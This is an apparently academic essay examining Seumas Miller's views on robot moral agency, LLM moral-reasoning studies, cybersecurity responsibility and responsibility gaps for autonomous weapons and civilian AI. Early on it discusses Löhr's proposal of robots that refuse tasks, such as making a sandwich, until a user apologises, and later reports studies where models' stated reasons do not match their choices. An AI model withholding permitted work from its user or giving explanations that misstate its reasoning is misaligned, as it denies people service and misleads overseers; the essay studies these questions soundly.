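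Löhr (2022) makes a bolder proposal in *Robot rights in joint action*. He sets aside human rights and considers the small entitlements people have against each other when they do things together. If two people are walking together and one goes too fast, the other is entitled to ask him to slow down. Löhr thinks we could say the same of certain robots, which he calls "cooperobs" and expects in the near future. They would respond to praise, assess whether criticism was justified, and refuse to cooperate when people treated them badly. Suppose John keeps pushing a household robot. The robot tells him to stop, and when he doesn't, it refuses to make him a sandwich until he apologises. For Löhr, John was not entitled to push it. Criticism and apology can make the terms of cooperation clear even if the robot feels nothing.

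Löhr may be right that this way of talking would be useful. But his further claim that the robot really has duties depends on the assumption that the function of moral vocabulary largely determines when we use it correctly. Miller would reject that assumption, because he thinks that only someone who can recognise a duty as a duty can have one.

Löhr's view also raises a practical worry. He says that the owner remains responsible if the robot breaks other people's property. But if the robot puts too much salt in the soup, he thinks the company that supplied it is not responsible and can simply reply that the algorithm still has to learn. That reply may be acceptable when the harm is salty soup, but it would not be if a system recommended ten times the right dose of a drug. Miller would then want to know who had decided that the system was ready for use.

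### Stand-ins for moral properties

Miller accepts that a robot without moral understanding might comply with moral rules if programmers could find reliable non-moral proxies for moral properties. They might, for instance, program a robot not to fire at bipeds that are unarmed or not wearing a certain uniform, instead of giving it a rule against killing innocent people.

One obstacle Miller sees is that terrorists and spies disguise themselves, can change their habits once they know which patterns give them away, and may be too few for machine learning to find a pattern. Another is that moral considerations conflict, often with no clear rule to settle them. Moral principles also depend on one another. For example, whether an attack puts civilians at unnecessary risk depends on whether the attack is necessary. What is happening elsewhere in a war can change what is right in a particular battle.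 Fairness also requires different things of a teacher marking essays than of a police officer questioning suspects.

In the weapons article, Miller concludes that nobody has yet found a robust correlation between moral properties and non-moral proxies, and that in all likelihood none exists. He infers this partly from the claim that moral properties are not reducible to physical ones. But properties can be correlated without being reducible to one another. Human soldiers also have to rely on clothing and movements to judge who is a civilian, and a disguise that fools a robot will often fool them too.

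Large language models provide a test that Miller does not consider. They learn from statistical patterns in text, so if their moral judgements are reliable, those patterns can serve as proxies. Results in 2025 were mixed. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. When the researchers hid the morally relevant features of a case among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at finding them.

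Much of the same team reached a more favourable result a year later. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added irrelevant details, emotional stories or old chat logs to the cases, and measured how similar the new lists were to the originals. Each model's average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, out of a maximum of 1, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about.

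Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined a test in which philosophers had listed the points that a good answer to a dilemma should cover. Models' answers had covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of these points. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists themselves, the lists from three leading models captured 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. But a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, captured 86 per cent, more than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although LLaMA's answers to the dilemmas were far worse. Naming the relevant considerations therefore seems to be easier than answering a dilemma well.

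These studies make it hard to maintain that no useful correlation exists, because in written cases, patterns in text do track many of the considerations that people think relevant. But this may not help a drone. Kilov and colleagues used a dictionary of morally loaded words to select clear cases, and a camera over a battlefield supplies no such words. They also admit that a model giving the same generic list every time would get a perfect score. Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which models that interpret video did far worse than people at understanding social norms. So Miller's claim is most plausible for war, where he mainly uses it.

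### Right answers and moral reasons

Even if a model's moral verdicts were perfectly reliable, it would not follow that the model acted for moral reasons, which robots cannot do according to premise 1. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) say that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, a version of this difficulty that they call the facsimile problem. Zhu and Lazar likewise say that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

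Some evidence suggests that models' stated reasons do not always guide their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that nearly all their explanations used the language of the highest stages of moral development, which psychologists find in few people. In some of the models, the stated justification did not match the chosen action. A model's appeal to fairness is therefore poor evidence that fairness influenced its choice. But people also rationalise, so the finding does not show that models never respond to reasons.

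Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, goes further and argues that reasons do not guide a language model's outputs at all. He holds that the model only maps inputs to probable outputs, and that picking among them at random is not choosing. *Against Coercion* (2026) defends the opposite view, that agency requires only a weak responsiveness to reasons and that current models arguably have it. It argues that they could not handle demanding conversations without keeping track of what their users want. But Miller requires responsiveness to moral reasons as moral reasons. Keeping track of what people want is a different ability, which a con artist also has.

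Whether any experiment could show that Miller is wrong depends on which of his grounds we consider. If a moral agent must be conscious and have emotions, no study of models' verdicts or explanations will settle the matter, however well the models do. If a moral agent needs only to act on moral considerations, experiments are more relevant. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposes dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer is not the correct one, to test whether a model's stated reasons determine its choice. Miller appeals to both grounds and does not say whether the second would be enough.

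The distinction also matters in practice. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of Haas's co-authors works, gives the example of a model that decides how to allocate organ transplants. The co-authors argue that showing that a model is morally competent is likely to be the best evidence that it will perform reliably at scale. A model that gets familiar cases right for irrelevant reasons may fail on unfamiliar ones.

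### Are the tasks still specialised?

Miller restricts his claims to existing and near-term robots, since nobody can yet confirm or refute claims about later ones. This restriction is sensible, but it means the claims need checking as the technology changes. It also fits awkwardly with his statement that robots are "constitutively unable" to perform morally significant joint actions, which sounds permanent.

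In the 2023 paper, Miller says that robots can perform only a narrow range of specialised tasks, in limited domains, that do not require moral judgement. In the 2025 article on robots, he adds that precise rules govern these tasks and that robots are restricted to them because they lack general intelligence. This is a fair description of a warehouse robot, but not of current language models. Kilov and colleagues report that such models give personal moral advice to millions of people, help to decide what others may say online, guide doctors' diagnoses and lawyers' research, and increasingly act as agents. One general-purpose model can do several of these jobs without a precise rule for each case. Deciding what people may say plainly requires moral judgement, whether or not the system making the decision is capable of it.

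Miller also says that robots *ought* to be instruments under human control, and a recommendation does not become false because people ignore it. Current systems can do a wide range of work, but this does not show that they care about anything or act for moral reasons. It does mean that Miller can no longer support premise 1 by pointing to how narrow the machines' work is, so he has to rely on his claims about consciousness, care and moral motives.

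## Who answers for cyberattacks and unpredictable AI

Suppose the drug database in the earlier example had been accurate, but criminals encrypted it for ransom, and a nurse who could not look up the right dose gave a patient a fatal one. Miller and Bossomaier (2024) discuss a case like this in *Cybersecurity, Ethics, and Collective Responsibility* and hold that the attacker, not the nurse, is morally responsible for the patient's death. This seems right, but it does not help the hospital much, since it is often hard to find out who carried out an attack. Their seventh chapter is therefore mainly about prospective responsibility, or what people should do beforehand to stop attacks from succeeding.

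### Webs of prevention

Miller and Bossomaier's answer is a "web of prevention", a combination of technology and institutions that serves a shared purpose. They borrow the term from work on biological threats. A web against COVID-19, for example, would include vaccines, contact-tracing apps and quarantine rules. They think that only fragments of a web against cyberattacks exist so far, and they do not expect a single worldwide one, because powerful states attack each other's computers. They also include cyberattacks in self-defence as part of the web, though they admit that this strains the word "prevention".

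Nearly everyone has responsibilities in this web. Employees should protect their passwords and report attacks, and managers should introduce security rules for them to follow. Banks should install technology that protects customers' details from identity thieves. Makers of internet-connected devices should build in security, and owners should use it. Governments should regulate and set up specialist agencies. Miller and Bossomaier count disinformation as a cyberthreat, so they also want governments to license mass social media platforms and require account holders to register their identities with an independent authority. Most people could still post anonymously.

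These duties depend on one another, because attackers can use one person's computer to reach many others. In 2021, attackers hid malicious code in an update to remote-management software from the firm Kaseya and effectively shut down a Swedish chain of 800 supermarkets. The book recommends installing suppliers' updates, but in this case an update carried the attack, so being careful did not protect the supermarkets from a failure elsewhere.

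Miller and Bossomaier say that a person who shares a collective end and does her part still shares responsibility if the joint effort fails. But someone who culpably neglects his part, knowing that this will make the effort fail, does not have the collective end. He is individually responsible for the failure, and there may be no collective responsibility. Oddly, this means that if an employee carelessly writes his password on a sticker and a burglar reads it, his colleagues share responsibility for the break-in. If he sells the burglar the password, they may not, even though the colleagues behaved the same way in both cases.

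Miller and Bossomaier argue that when enough people need security and nobody can provide it alone, people have a collective duty to set up institutions that will. This argument does not require people to have a common end already, so it can apply to web users even if they do not seem to be acting jointly. The owner of an insecure smart fridge, for example, probably has no end in common with the power company that hackers use his fridge to attack. Once set up, the institutions turn the general duty into particular ones. Before there were forensics units, for instance, nobody had the duty to examine hard drives that a computer forensics specialist now has. Other people may then have no further duty to help with that work, and may even have a duty to keep out of the way.

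### Is there a responsibility gap?

Miller takes a similar approach to lethal autonomous weapons, which can find, track and destroy targets without human intervention once someone has programmed and activated them. He cites a UN report that a drone attacked soldiers this way in Libya in 2020. Some of these weapons adjust themselves as they learn, which makes them less predictable.

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that weapons that pick their own targets create a responsibility gap. He held that people can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. In his view, the programmers cannot, because a system that learns may do things they neither intended nor predicted, and they may have warned the army about this. The commander cannot either, because her orders do not determine what the weapon will do. The machine cannot answer for the deaths because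 there is no way to punish it.

In an April 2025 policy note, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller replies that unpredictability does not excuse anyone who knew about it. Politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon when they know, or should know, that its effects are unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller says flatly that there is no moral responsibility gap, though there may be a legal one. In his October article on autonomous weapons, he gives almost the same argument but says only that there is "arguably" no moral gap, and he does not explain the change.

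In the October article, Miller adds a point about opaque AI, referring to the fourth chapter of the 2024 book. Even the designers of an AI system may not understand how it works, which is known as the black box problem. Nobody can be confident that a weapon using such a system will comply with the rule against attacking civilians. Miller concludes that leaders should follow the precautionary principle, and that those who ignore it are, other things being equal, responsible for what goes wrong.

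Miller holds leaders responsible for what they should have known, but he mentions manufacturers only if they actually had the information. Read literally, his wording would let a manufacturer avoid responsibility by not testing its weapons, which he presumably does not intend.

In the 2024 book, Miller and Bossomaier compare an autonomous weapon to a pack of trained dogs. A villain gives his dogs the scent of a victim and orders them to kill. They chase the victim deep into a forest, where the villain can no longer call them off. He is still a murderer, and would be even if the scent belonged to a class of people and he did not know which of them the dogs would find.

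The comparison shows that someone can be responsible for a killing he could no longer stop, but the villain wanted a death. Sparrow's problem is harder when the dogs kill someone their owner was trying to protect. Miller and Bossomaier do consider a case in which a weapon mistakes a civilian for a terrorist, and people discover the error at the last minute but cannot stop the killing. They hold the designers jointly responsible for leaving out an override, and the intelligence staff jointly responsible for the mistaken identification. This is a good answer for that example, but only because somebody in it was at fault.

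Suppose instead that an army tests a drone thoroughly and finds that it mistakes one civilian vehicle in ten thousand for a military one. A commander uses it in an area that most civilians have left, and it destroys an ambulance. She did not foresee this strike, but she knew the drone would sometimes hit the wrong vehicle. It seems fair to hold her responsible, though perhaps not to blame her, just as it would be if she had fired artillery with a known error rate.

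Now suppose that the drone has learned to hide behind other aircraft and brings down a rescue helicopter, which nobody had foreseen. The commander knew only that a system that learns may surprise people. If such general knowledge were enough to make her responsible, almost anyone who uses something complicated would have to answer for whatever follows. Miller's argument is most plausible if it requires more specific knowledge, of the kind of harm that might occur and how serious it might be. The commander whose drone hit the ambulance meets that test, because she knew that the drone sometimes mistook civilian vehicles for military ones. The commander whose drone brought down the helicopter does not, so Sparrow's gap remains in her case.

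Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that people can be responsible without foresight or fault. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver caused the death, and like all drivers he had an obligation to guard against accidents. Kiener thinks this is enough to make him "strictly morally answerable", so he owes the parents an explanation, even if it is only that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control. Kiener applies this to AI and concludes that there is an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap.

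The driver would behave badly if he dismissed the accident as nothing to do with him. But Sparrow could accept this and still maintain that there is a responsibility gap, because Kiener distinguishes owing someone an answer from deserving blame or punishment. Sparrow could give Miller the same reply, since Miller distinguishes responsibility from blame.

Isaac Taylor makes a similar point in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, where he finds that existing models of collective responsibility either do not apply to harms from AI or do too little to remove the problems people associate with a responsibility gap. In a short reply, Wood (2024) argues that, despite the hype about autonomous weapons, there will almost always be at least one person who is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy them and for everything that follows.

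Wood is right that weapons do not deploy themselves, which philosophers can forget when they discuss machines in the abstract. But Sparrow knew that somebody gives the order. He denied that this person is fairly responsible for *everything* that follows, and pointing to the order does not settle that. Wood's reply answers Taylor's first complaint better than his second. It identifies someone to question, but if that person took every reasonable precaution, a bereaved family may still feel that nobody has really answered for the death.

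### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Which weapons Miller finds acceptable depends on what people can do once a mission has begun. If a human is *in* the loop, the weapon can attack only if a person decides it should. If a human is *on* the loop, the weapon can attack without such a decision, but a person can override it. If humans are *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene after activating the weapon. Miller would prohibit this last kind. He would also keep autonomous weapons out of ordinary policing, and he thinks states should surely ban nuclear-armed ones.

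Miller prefers to keep a human in the loop wherever workable. For example, software might find a camouflaged vehicle in a large forest. An analyst checks close-up images to confirm that the people in it are enemy combatants, and the commander tells the operator to lock the weapon onto the vehicle. The machine then guides the weapon better than a person could. Miller holds all three people jointly morally responsible for the attack, though the operator may be less responsible than the other two.

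Sometimes an operator has no time to check each target. Miller imagines a warship under attack from a squadron of aircraft, with no civilians nearby. The operator could still stop the whole system if, for instance, the aircraft turned out to belong to an ally, and Miller thinks an on-the-loop weapon could be justified here. More tentatively, he allows that one might be justified against a single suicide bomber who is about to destroy much of a city, even though using it would probably harm some civilians nearby. In that case the operator could physically press the override button but would have no time to judge whether she should.

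The button seems to add nothing in the last case. The commanders who chose in advance to use the weapon make the real decision, and Miller holds them jointly responsible. But if a decision made in advance is good enough there, it might also be good enough for a weapon with no button.

Wood (2026) argues for roughly this conclusion in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. He thinks people can keep meaningful control over a weapon by limiting its targets and operations before they release it. His analogy is a smart thermostat that learns to keep his office at a temperature he finds comfortable, and that he can adjust only early in the morning. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers from the cold. Wood says that he controlled the thermostat all along and that he failed in his duty to his colleague.

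Miller can agree that Wood is responsible for the cold room, since his villain is responsible for what the dogs do in the forest. Their disagreement is about the ban. Miller and Bossomaier want an override because the facts may change after launch, as when an enemy submarine turns out to be under the control of one's own forces. This is a reason to expect fewer wrongful deaths with an override, but it doesn't show that nobody would be responsible without one. So they can consistently support a ban while denying that there is a responsibility gap. Miller overstates the case when he says that it is very difficult to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override. One obvious reason is that an enemy can jam the radio link the override depends on.

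A ban could also lead to more deaths. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that a commander may do wrong by refusing to use AI where it could reasonably be expected to reduce civilian harm. Miller's preference for a human in the loop partly allows for this, because it applies only where such a weapon is fit for a morally acceptable purpose, but his ban on out-of-the-loop weapons has no such condition.

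### New duties and institutional punishment

Miller proposes redesigning people's roles where nobody yet has the right responsibility. For example, a navy that expects its ships to face mass air attacks can plan when to use an on-the-loop weapon and make certain commanders jointly responsible for using it properly. Those commanders then have a joint moral duty that nobody had before. If they neglect it, the navy can discipline them, and in some cases a court could convict them.

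This partly answers Sparrow's objection, because someone who takes on a clearly defined duty can hardly complain that it is unfair to ask how she carried it out. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines a more direct method, in which people take responsibility for an AI system's harm simply by declaring that they do. An advantage of Miller's method is that a role can come with training, information and the power to act. But it works only for future harms, because if nobody was responsible when a weapon killed someone, creating a role afterwards will not change that.

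The new role may also merely supply someone to blame. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an effective human in the loop must understand the system's proposals and how it works, weigh the relevant moral and legal considerations, and have enough time to do all this. Buddeberg doubts that such people will always be available. If nobody understands why a system reached a result, the person overseeing it cannot justify that result.

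Miller would agree with much of this. He says analysts must resist relying too heavily on AI, and designers should shape roles and technology so that people can exercise moral judgement. But if a system really is a black box, an analyst can't see inside it, however her role is designed. She can check its conclusion against other evidence, as Miller's analyst does with the close-up images. Where there is no other evidence, her duty should probably be to refuse.

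Miller also suggests that the law could hold an institution, or a unit within it, criminally liable for a very bad outcome that its members jointly produced, in addition to any individual convictions. The unit would consist of the jointly culpable members, who could include people who merely failed to report or prevent what others were doing. Punishment would depend largely on how serious the outcome was, for example how many people died, but commanders would generally be punished more than their subordinates.

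The proposal is meant for cases in which many people each do a little wrong. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses a ferry disaster after which an official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, yet the courts identified no individual who was seriously enough at fault. Miller's proposal would let a court punish the unit without pretending that one sailor or manager was the main culprit. But the members must still be culpable, so if each of them had a good excuse, under Miller's individualism there is nobody to form the unit. And because the punishment depends on the number of deaths, two equally careless units could receive very different sentences through luck.

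### From armies to civilian AI

Miller's argument fits armies well because someone has authority to deploy the weapon, the people involved have defined roles, and in his examples the commander connects the analysts, who know about the target, with the operators, who attack it. Writers on AI ethics often propose command responsibility as a way to close the responsibility gap, as *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* observes, but civilian AI often has no commander.

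Suppose a company releases a general-purpose language model, a small firm uses it to build a tool that sorts patients' messages by urgency, and a clinic buys the tool. The tool marks a message about chest pain as routine, and the patient dies. Wood's point that someone decided to deploy applies to all three, since the company released the model, the firm built the tool and the clinic switched it on. But the company knew only that its model makes mistakes, not that anyone would use it for this. The firm knew about the use but could not tell why the model made mistakes. The clinic knew its patients but very little about the software. Nobody had the combined knowledge that Miller expects of a commander, or the authority to demand it from the others.

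Wood thinks his argument about weapons probably extends to civilian systems, with modifications. He quotes the view that a way of controlling AI that is acceptable in war should be at least as acceptable in fields that are no more dangerous. That may be true of the level of risk, but in the clinic's case the difficulty lies in how the people are organised. Kiener describes a case of this kind, in which a self-driving vehicle kills someone after engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users have all played a part. He sees the practical problem as dealing with so many answerable people.

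Miller and Bossomaier's webs of prevention apply to the clinic better than the argument about weapons does, because they do not require a chain of command. A regulator could require the firm to test its tool on urgent messages, the company to disclose known weaknesses of its model, and the clinic to have a nurse review the messages the tool marks as routine. If the nurse then skipped the review, it would be clear who had failed to do what. The three organisations would not need a collective end, though each would have to know what the others were relying on it to do.

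But somebody has to create these duties. Buddeberg draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people share a responsibility to identify problems together and to make sure someone has the task of solving them. She also draws on Iris Marion Young, who argued that everyone whose actions help sustain an injustice, including its victims, shares responsibility for changing it, though not all to the same degree. Young's main example was sweatshops, and Buddeberg compares conditions there with those of the badly paid workers who label data for AI systems. Unlike Miller, Young does not require people to share an end in order to share responsibility.

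That makes Buddeberg's account easier to apply to civilian AI, where a user in Germany and a data labeller in East Africa may not know the other exists. But it also makes the account less useful for working out who failed. If no regulator has required anyone to check the clinic's tool, her view seems to make very many people responsible for that, and each of them can reasonably wonder why he in particular should act.
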